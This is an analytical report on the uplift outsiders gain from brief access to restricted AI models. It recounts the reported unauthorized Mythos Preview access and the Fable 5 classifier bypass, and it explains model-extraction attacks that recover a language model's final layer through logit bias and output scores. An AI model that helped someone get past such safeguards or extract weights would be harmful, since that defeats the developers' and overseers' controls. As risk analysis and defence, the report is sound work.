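# How much outsiders gain from brief black-box access to a restricted AI model

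## What is brief black-box access, and what counts as uplift?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and writes text in reply. Training produces the model's weights, a huge set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer. Users of most leading commercial models never get a copy. They send prompts through a chat application, or from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's servers run the model and return the answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access roughly as the ability to query the model and observe its outputs without being able to inspect the weights or the computation in between.

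A restricted model is one that its developer keeps in-house, offers only to vetted customers, or releases with some abilities blocked. Outsiders sometimes gain access to such models anyway, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and keep it for hours, days or weeks. The access window runs from their first query until someone cuts them off.

### From a chat window to a copy of the weights

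The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ranks models by how much access outsiders have. Fully closed models are unavailable to outsiders. In order of increasing access, other models are available only within a single application, accept requests from other people's code, let customers fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples), or let anyone download their weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access by what the user can see: black-box users see outputs, grey-box users get a limited view of the internals, and white-box users see the internals in full.

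Claude Mythos Preview shows why a developer might hold a model back. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced it on 7 April 2026 but declined to make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives its cybersecurity skills as the main reason. In testing, Mythos Preview autonomously found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in major operating systems and web browsers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the company was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and join those into complete attacks.

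The same skills help defenders, so Anthropic offered the model to organisations that look after important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations. They reached the model through Anthropic's API or one of three cloud platforms.

Black-box access is query access, which leaves the developer with options that theft of the weights would remove. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists updating the safety filters, monitoring usage, revoking access, and shutting the system down. Someone whose query access has ended keeps only the answers they already collected, whereas a thief with the weights could strip out the safeguards and run copies indefinitely, and nobody could recall them. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly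 documented case of such a theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Uplift and lasting gain

Uplift is what an actor can do with access to the restricted model beyond what the best freely available alternative would allow. "Freely available" means open to anyone, whether or not there is a charge. If *R* is how well someone does a task with the restricted model, and *B* is how well the same person does it with the best alternative, such as a search engine, a textbook or another AI model, then uplift is *R* − *B*. It can be zero, or negative if the model misleads its user. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

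Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to measure uplift as a ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. A ratio of 5 means that people performed five times as well with AI. Ratios can be compared across tasks measured in different units. When unaided performance is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a flag for a wholly new capability. Their baseline, however, is conventional tools such as search engines and ordinary software. This baseline overstates what a person gains from brief access to a restricted model, because other strong models were on sale the whole time.

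An experiment in the system card shows how much measured uplift depends on this choice. Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. One group had only the internet, another had Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's previous leading model), and a third had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. The Mythos group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus group 6.6. Anthropic calls the improvement over the internet-only group significant. The improvement over Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, was 2.3 fewer failures on average, based on groups of 12 and 10 people. No participant produced a complete protocol, so the measured uplift was zero if all that matters is whether the procedure would have worked.

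*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers do not agree on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Anthropic's system card uses 2023 tools as the baseline for its chemical and biological tests. There is a serious argument for this choice, because if each new model is compared only with the last and is a little more dangerous, every release looks safe while the total danger grows. But this is mainly an argument about which models to release. A laboratory investigating one incident wants to know what one group of people gained from it, and the post-AI baseline seems clearly right for that. The worry about accumulating danger does still apply to a long series of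 small incidents.

Even when people agree in principle on the baseline, they can disagree about how good the alternatives are. In June 2026, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the US government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks" (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Many of them said they regularly used other models for security work. They were also asking the government to lift an order restricting the Mythos models, so they had some motive to downplay the danger.

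Anthropic's own scores suggest that how much an outsider gains depends on the task. On CyberGym, a test in which a model must reproduce known flaws in open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. In a separate test of turning crashes in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits, Mythos Preview made use of four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 managed one, unreliably. An outsider would therefore have gained something in locating flaws and a good deal more in developing exploits. Neither comparison includes rival companies' models, which could narrow both gaps.

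Some uplift ends when access does, because the outsider can no longer ask the model to explain an error, repair a broken program or take on a new target. The rest is lasting gain. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes company engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. An exploit like that keeps working after access ends, until somebody fixes the flaw, so one night of access can produce a larger lasting gain than a month of casual questions.

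### Query budget, data budget and interface profile

The length of the access window is a poor guide to how much an outsider can collect in it. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) offer a better description, (*Q*, *D*, *P*). They devised it for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and used it to show that the assessment of one defence depends on the assumed attacker. The description applies equally well to other uses of a model.

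*Q* is the query budget, the total number of calls the outsider can make. An account that allows 1,000 requests a day and stays open for five days gives *Q* = 5,000. The budget depends on the outsider's money, the provider's quotas and monitoring, and the outsider's ability to get around those controls. Money may be the least restrictive of these limits. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. At those rates, 100,000 prompts of 200 tokens with answers of 1,000 tokens would cost about $13,000.

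*D* is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the outsider has available to send. Someone with 500 problems has *D* = 500. With 5,000 calls, they can submit each problem ten times and keep the best answers. If *Q* is smaller than *D*, the outsider has to choose which prompts to send. Earlier work on extracting models usually treated the two budgets as one. Libon and colleagues separate them because another call is cheap, while another good prompt takes effort and often expertise.

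*P*, the interface profile, covers what the interface accepts, how the provider processes the output, and what the interface returns. For example, two outsiders with identical budgets may send the same mathematics problem through different interfaces. One receives the answer with a short summary of the working, while the other receives the full reasoning trace (the working the model writes before its answer) and the probability the model gave to each token. The second outsider therefore gets more information from each call.

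Real interfaces differ in these ways and change over time. OpenAI and Anthropic have both returned summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace, and many providers have restricted the token probabilities they once offered. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also removed a feature that let users write the opening words of the model's reply. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) describes the barest case, in which the outsider obtains only a list of pairs (*x*, *T*(*x*)), where *x* is a prompt and *T*(*x*) is the teacher model's response.

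This framework counts only calls and prompts towards the attacker's budget. Sorting the answers, throwing out bad ones and training a student model all happen on the outsider's own machines, where the provider has no control. After brief access is cut off, the outsider can therefore keep working on the collected answers for as long as they like. Libon and colleagues also recommend judging the budgets against the attacker's "next-best alternative", such as training a comparable model from scratch. As with uplift, the comparison is with what the attacker could do without access.

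### Safeguards, skill and the length of the lead

Three further facts matter in an incident, and (*Q*, *D*, *P*) captures them partly or not at all.

Brief black-box access can also differ in whether the safeguards were active. The interface profile can include output filters, but safeguards also include the model's training to refuse harmful requests and the checks on who holds an account. Safeguards can vary between users of the same model. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored its vetted partners for misuse but did not block their exchanges, so that defenders could work freely. An intruder using a partner's account would have had the same freedom.

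Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026, but with classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for misuse). When these flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anyone who wanted Fable 5 for those purposes would get no uplift over Opus 4.8 without a jailbreak, an input that defeats the safeguards. Active safeguards also make a model look weaker than it is. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* raises this as a problem for outside evaluators, and it applies equally to intruders.

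Uplift also depends on the user's skill and preparation. A novice has a low *B*, which leaves more room for uplift, while an expert starts from a higher *B* but can tell a good answer from a bad one. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview on biological and chemical threats thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that this might only mean people fail to spot errors outside their own field. Vaccaro and colleagues list other things that could raise uplift, including familiarity with the model, supporting software that lets it use tools, and repeated sessions in which the user learns what works. Someone who has all this ready on the first day, with prompts already written, will get far more from a week of access than someone who arrives unprepared. The engineers who got an exploit overnight were Anthropic staff, so they probably don't represent typical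 amateurs.

The last fact is how long the restricted model stays ahead. As public models improve, *B* rises and the uplift shrinks, even for someone who still has access. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and nine weeks later released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted successor that Anthropic rates as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So for ordinary programming or analysis, an outsider who got into Mythos Preview in April had a head start of about two months.

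The lead lasted longer in cybersecurity because Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. *B* also doesn't always rise smoothly. Later in June, Anthropic disabled both new models for all customers to comply with the government order that the security experts were protesting, then restored them afterwards. Anyone who wants comparable ability in a model they can download and use without a provider watching has to wait for open-weight models to catch up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that these models trail the leading closed ones by six months to a year. A nine-week lead gives someone with a working exploit plenty of time to use it, but leaves little time to train and use a rival model.

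There are five things that an outsider might carry out of an access window:

- Carefully chosen queries might recover parts of the model itself, such as some of its weights.
- The model's answers might serve as training data for another model, which would keep some of the teacher's ability.
- The outsider might leave with finished work, such as a software exploit, that needs no further help from the model.
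- Time spent with the model might teach prompting methods that also work on other models or on later versions.
- The outsider might learn how capable the model is, which its developer may not have made public.

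## What has happened when outsiders reached a restricted model?

The clearest public case of outsiders using a restricted model without permission began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A second episode, in June, raised alarm over an ability that Anthropic had tried to block in a publicly available model.

### The Mythos Preview intrusion

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models. They run bots that search GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for details that developers have left unprotected.

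The group seems to have needed more persistence than skill to get in. One member had permission to use Anthropic models and the related software through contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to the extract from Bloomberg's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group then guessed Mythos Preview's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers, had exposed that format. The group had black-box access through an account that Anthropic had good reason to trust, and nobody has reported that they copied the weights.

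Bloomberg's source said that the group used the model regularly and still had access when the story came out (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The group therefore had access for at least two weeks. Anthropic has not said when that access ended.

According to the source, the group sent no prompts about cybersecurity and tried tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. The source also said that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. If this account is right, the group gained an early impression of a new model but almost no uplift, since models that anyone could buy in April 2026 could also build simple websites.

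Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes a passage reporting that the source showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. These are good evidence that the group had access, but they don't show which prompts the group avoided. The only evidence for that is the word of this one anonymous source. Gizmodo noted that the source's own contracting job supplied the way in, and the source said they feared reprisal, so they had good reason to describe the group as harmless.

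The source admitted that the group was trying not to get caught, which makes the account a little more believable, because someone inventing an excuse would probably have claimed only good intentions. Avoiding the subject of cyberattacks would also have been a sensible way to stay unnoticed, since Anthropic was known to be worried about them. But the source could speak only for the prompts they knew about, and other members could have sent different ones.

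### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. On 22 April a spokesperson said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* called the breach possible and said the company confirmed its investigation a day after Bloomberg's story. The spokesperson's wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic may have learned of the intrusion from the press.

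SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the company also said it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor's environment or of any effect on its own systems. This suggests that the group did not steal the weights, which would have required access to systems it apparently never touched. The statement is much less reassuring about black-box access, because a person with a working account can collect thousands of answers, or a finished exploit, without breaching the developer's systems.

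Most of the story therefore rests on the anonymous source and the documents Bloomberg saw. This includes the date the access began, the route in, the number of people, the harmless prompts and the other unreleased models. Later in April, VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had revoked the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Techopedia noted that the company had not said whether anyone had removed data. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings from its investigation.

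David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He also estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies could use the model, and said this made a leak almost inevitable. This second point is good, and it grew stronger as the programme expanded. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that by June, Anthropic had given the US government a list of 111 more organisations that were to get access and had then added about 50 others. Each new organisation brings more accounts that someone could misuse. The claim about China is a guess, and no one has produced evidence for it, though it may be a sensible assumption for defenders to plan around.

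How much the outsiders gained from Mythos Preview depends on what they asked it to do. A model that is dangerous when used to attack software can be of little consequence when used to build websites, though the security failure is the same in both cases. Daring Fireball, a technology blog, considered only two possibilities: either the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed and the leak was a colossal error, or the leak was harmless and the company had exaggerated the danger.

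### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public behind classifiers and gave a small group of vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 do some of the security work that its classifiers were meant to stop.

Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company about the problem. Herrera and Nolan write that the matter then reached the government almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings on an 11 June call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that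 evening and the next morning.

The two sides give different accounts of what followed on Friday 12 June. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

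At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., three days after Fable 5's public release.

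### The government's reasons

The administration did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis, because it lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He doubted that the law covers a public system whose users only send queries through an API.

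The government's reasons therefore come from Sacks's posts and from mostly anonymous officials. They mainly argued that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber abilities in a model stronger than any other on the market. An official told Axios that rival models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass Mythos's level. The government had recent experience to draw on. The Associated Press reported that Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a Senate hearing on 11 June that the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours.

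Officials had also lost confidence in Anthropic's judgement. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" about the release. Some of the distrust came from the list of organisations with access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that one late addition was a South Korean telecommunications company which the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the government had asked Anthropic some weeks earlier to cut off a global telecommunications firm, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. Other accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the *Post*, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

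The most serious and least supported claim is that a Chinese-linked group gained access. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected such a group of having already used the jailbreak Amazon found. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* describes a suspicion that such a group had got into Mythos 5 itself, which would be considerably worse because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards to get around. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. If either version is true, a capable adversary had some access for some time in June, and the public record contains nothing about what it gained.

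A bipartisan group of House members asked for a fuller explanation on 18 June (Duncan, 2026), but Congress could not get one. In August, senators were still warning about a "black-box U.S. Government process" (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

### Was the bypass worth anything?

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow, unlike a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once. The company said that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 without finding one. It also said the technique it had seen turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

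Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's later, more thorough tests. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Every model that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. There were at least eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

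The uplift was therefore about zero for everything in Amazon's report. This result calls for some caution, because Anthropic ran the tests on its own behalf while its most important product was offline. It did have outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained.

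To some extent, Anthropic was judging the answers that the bypass had produced, while officials were judging the model behind the classifiers and what it might produce next. Amazon's report could show only the minimum that the technique would yield, because results on easy flaws can't establish whether it would have worked on harder targets. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models, and the evidence favours that view, but an official who had just heard about the classified systems might reasonably have wanted the claim checked before the model stayed online. Anthropic had also encouraged such worries. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a remark by Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release.

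The security executives who protested against the order agreed with Anthropic about the facts. Led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, they sent an open letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to SC Media, they argued that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review. They also argued that adversaries must be assumed to have frontier models, or earlier ones almost as powerful, so the ban would hinder only defenders.

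The letter's signatories said that the Mythos models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, but also that it was dangerous to take the best defensive tools away. These claims are in tension, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little while the model is offline, just as attackers gain little from a jailbreak. The stronger complaint is probably that hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's estimate, lost the model, and most of them presumably had no interest in software flaws.

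### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by the Sunday after the order. On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations, which Lutnick's letter called "certain trusted partners", to use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide on 1 July.

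In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

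None of this has to do with nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had done about foreign nationals, and the company's own account mentions no new check on where its users come from. The ban on foreigners was probably a way to force the model offline, since export law was the tool available to the Commerce Department. That fits Sacks's account, in which the administration wanted Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and turned to export controls when it did neither.

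### Incidents at other developers

Less has been reported about other developers. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes a mistake at OpenAI in which an internal model menu briefly went live and some developers tried GPT-5.5 before its release. The menu also listed several other internal models. An investing site is weak evidence for this, so the report is best treated as a lead. If the report is accurate, the developers had brief access to a model that was on general sale by June, and any advantage they gained had ended by then.

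Companies have little reason to announce such lapses, and outsiders who want to keep their access have even less. The April intrusion became public because one of the people involved talked to a journalist. There could easily be unreported cases at Anthropic or elsewhere, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of how often outsiders get in.

### What reports of access can establish

A live demonstration proves that someone can reach a model at that moment, and dated screenshots can show that the access began days or weeks earlier. Bloomberg used both to establish that the group had access and roughly how long it lasted. Neither kind of evidence can show how many prompts the group sent, what the answers contained or who else received copies. A claim that nobody asked about cybersecurity is especially hard for outsiders to check, because they would need to see every prompt.

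Amazon's researchers, by contrast, wrote down what they had obtained. Anthropic, the government and at least one independent expert could read that record and test other models on the same flaws, so there is now a fairly good answer to how useful the bypass was. But the researchers' report cannot show whether anyone else found the technique, so the suspicion about a Chinese-linked group remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

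The provider could answer more of these questions from its own logs, if it kept them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data, citing the need to study jailbreaks. Thirty days of records would cover an intrusion as long as the one Bloomberg described, if somebody noticed it in time. If an intrusion went unnoticed for three months, the first two months of records would already be gone. Even a complete log would not show what the outsiders did with the model's answers.

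## Can queries recover the model itself?

Model extraction can mean recovering the target's parameters (also called weights) or building a separate model that behaves like the target. Researchers have recovered every parameter of some very small models, and one layer of a few commercial language models. Nobody has published a recovery of a whole commercial language model, and fairly simple arithmetic shows that brief, text-only access would not be enough to achieve one.

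### Early extraction attacks

By 2016, several companies let customers train prediction models on their servers, and some let customers charge others to use those models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a user could often work out the whole model from its answers. The easiest target was logistic regression. It takes *d* numbers describing a case, such as a loan applicant's age and income, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total *t* into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)). The services returned that probability very precisely, so a user could convert it back into *t* and get one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. With *d* + 1 unknowns, *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all. The logistic regressions in the experiment took 41 queries on average.

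A small neural network with 2,225 parameters has no such simple solution, but 11,125 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

Language models were far too large for this approach, so Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, trained copies to imitate them instead. Their targets were versions of BERT, a public language model that developers adapt to particular tasks. They sent nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages to a question-answering model and trained their own BERT on the replies. The copy scored 86.1 out of 100 on a standard test, against 90.6 for the original, and the queries cost an estimated $115. But the copy was not the same model as the original, and on new nonsense questions like those in its training, its answers matched the original's with a score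 of only 59.2.

### How output scores reveal the last layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first extraction of precise weights from a commercial language model. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reported the same weakness at about the same time.

The attack exploits how a model calculates the probabilities for its next token. The model first turns the prompt into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state *g*, where *h* is the model's hidden width. The final layer is a table of weights, *W*, with a row for each token in the vocabulary and *h* columns. Multiplying *W* by *g* gives a score for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens,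 while *h* is typically a few thousand, so a list of 100,000 scores has only a few thousand degrees of freedom.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two. Its final layer has two columns, (1, 0, 2, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 1, −1, 2), and every list of scores is a weighted sum of them. A prompt with the hidden state (1, 1) gives the scores (1, 1, 3, 0, 5), and one with the hidden state (2, 1) gives (2, 1, 5, 1, 8). A third prompt, with the hidden state (1, 2), gives (1, 2, 4, −1, 7), which is three times the first list minus the second. If every further list is also a weighted sum of the first two, an outsider who sees only the scores can conclude that the width is two.

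The same test works on real models. The outsider collects lists of scores until new ones stop adding independent directions, and the number of directions is the hidden width. Rounding errors add weak extra directions, so in practice the outsider looks for the point where the strength of the directions drops sharply. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

The scores also reveal most of the final layer. In the toy model, the first two lists of scores can stand in for the true columns, because every later list is also a mixture of those two lists. The outsider cannot tell which pair the model uses. If *G* is any invertible *h* × *h* table of numbers, a model with the final layer *WG* and the hidden state *G*⁻¹*g* produces the same scores. The attack therefore recovers *W* only up to a linear transformation, which leaves *h*² numbers undetermined.

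No commercial interface known to Carlini and colleagues returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens (a setting called logit bias). The researchers used this setting to move other tokens into the top five a few at a time, until they had every token's score. At four new scores per call, a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 calls for each prompt, and the attack needs slightly more than *h* prompts. Finding the width alone takes fewer calls, because each prompt then needs scores for only slightly more than *h* tokens.

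### What the attack cost and what it missed

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two smaller OpenAI models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. For a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the width for about $200 and estimated that recovering the final layer would cost about $2,000 more. They stopped there to protect the weights, and agreed not to publish the width. Finlayson and colleagues measured a width of about 4,600 on another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and guessed that the true figure was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two.

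The final layer is a small part of a model. If Finlayson and colleagues are right about the width, and about their guess of roughly 7 billion active parameters, the layer holds about 410 million weights, or 6% of the total. In a model with a trillion weights, a width of 10,000 and the same vocabulary, it would hold 0.1%. The remaining layers do nearly all of the computation, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for recovering them, because the simple algebra doesn't work through the non-linear steps in each layer. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. Finlayson and colleagues point out that knowing the width doesn't let a competitor improve its own model.

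### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. According to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, most commercial providers now reveal at most the log probability of the token the model generated, and no longer offer logit bias. Other accounts differ. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering log probabilities, and only for a handful of models. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), many leading interfaces, including Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models, expose scores for the top 20 tokens. Providers probably change these settings often, and differently for each model.

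For the cheap attack, logit bias matters more than the number of visible scores. Without it, an outsider sees only the highest-scoring tokens, which vary from prompt to prompt. Logit bias lets an outsider recover the scores even from an interface that returns only text, at roughly ten times the cost. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that rounding errors in the provider's arithmetic can expose information that the earlier attacks missed. Using only text replies, they recovered a small model's final layer, a 512-by-64 table, up to a linear transformation. A provider can prevent this rounding leak by changing the order of two calculations.

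Ellis and colleagues tried to find a model's width without logit bias, using only the log probability of each chosen token. They sampled the same prompts repeatedly until enough tokens had appeared under enough prompts to fill a usable table. Across 32 open models, their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters. For models above 3 billion parameters, these estimates were off by about 53% on average, even when the researchers already knew the width.

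Getting an approximate description of a model's shape typically took 400 billion tokens, which would cost at least $10 million at Mythos Preview's price for input tokens. Ellis and colleagues also describe a much simpler method by Li (2026), which needs only text and estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it gets right. Learning a restricted model's size this way would not give an outsider any of its weights.

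### Progress on the inner layers

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why methods that exactly recovered small networks failed on production language models. These models take words as input, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount and observe the effect. They use more complex non-linear functions than the methods relied on. They contain attention and other components the methods could not handle. They are also far larger, and their outputs have limited precision.

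Researchers have since dealt with some of these obstacles in the laboratory. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) records an earlier recovery of a simple network with 1.2 million parameters. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) covers attention in a simplified setting and, by its own account, has no immediate implications. The most complete result came on 3 December 2026, when Zheng, Chen and Dong reported recovering an entire transformer block, the unit that language models stack dozens of times (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*). The largest block they recovered had just over a million parameters. The attack took between a quarter and half a query per parameter, which is possible because each reply was a list of 256 numbers. It worked even when the target calculated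 at the low precision common in real systems, though less exactly.

This removes three of the five obstacles, at least for one block with artificial weights, but the other two remain. Zheng and colleagues could feed any numbers directly into the block and read the raw numbers that came out, while a user of a commercial model can only send words, which pass through every block before an answer appears. A trillion-parameter model is also about a million times larger than their biggest target. They mention a separate attack from November 2026 on models with several layers, but those models were also small and artificial, and the attacker could read internal values that no commercial interface returns.

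A model's output scores also lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, and knowing its shape would narrow down the final layer further. But even the best known method for finding that shape takes around *h*³ queries, according to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026). For a model of width *h* = 4,096, that is nearly 70 billion queries.

These methods could improve quickly. Zheng and colleagues disclose that AI contributed substantially to their paper, and AI systems have recently solved much older mathematical problems. So it would be unwise to rely on the lack of a known method, and a limit that holds for every possible method is more useful.

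### How much a text answer can carry

If the interface returns only text and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each returned token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information, so *n* returned tokens carry at most 16.6*n* bits. The outsider's prompts don't raise this limit, because the outsider wrote them from what they already knew and the earlier answers.

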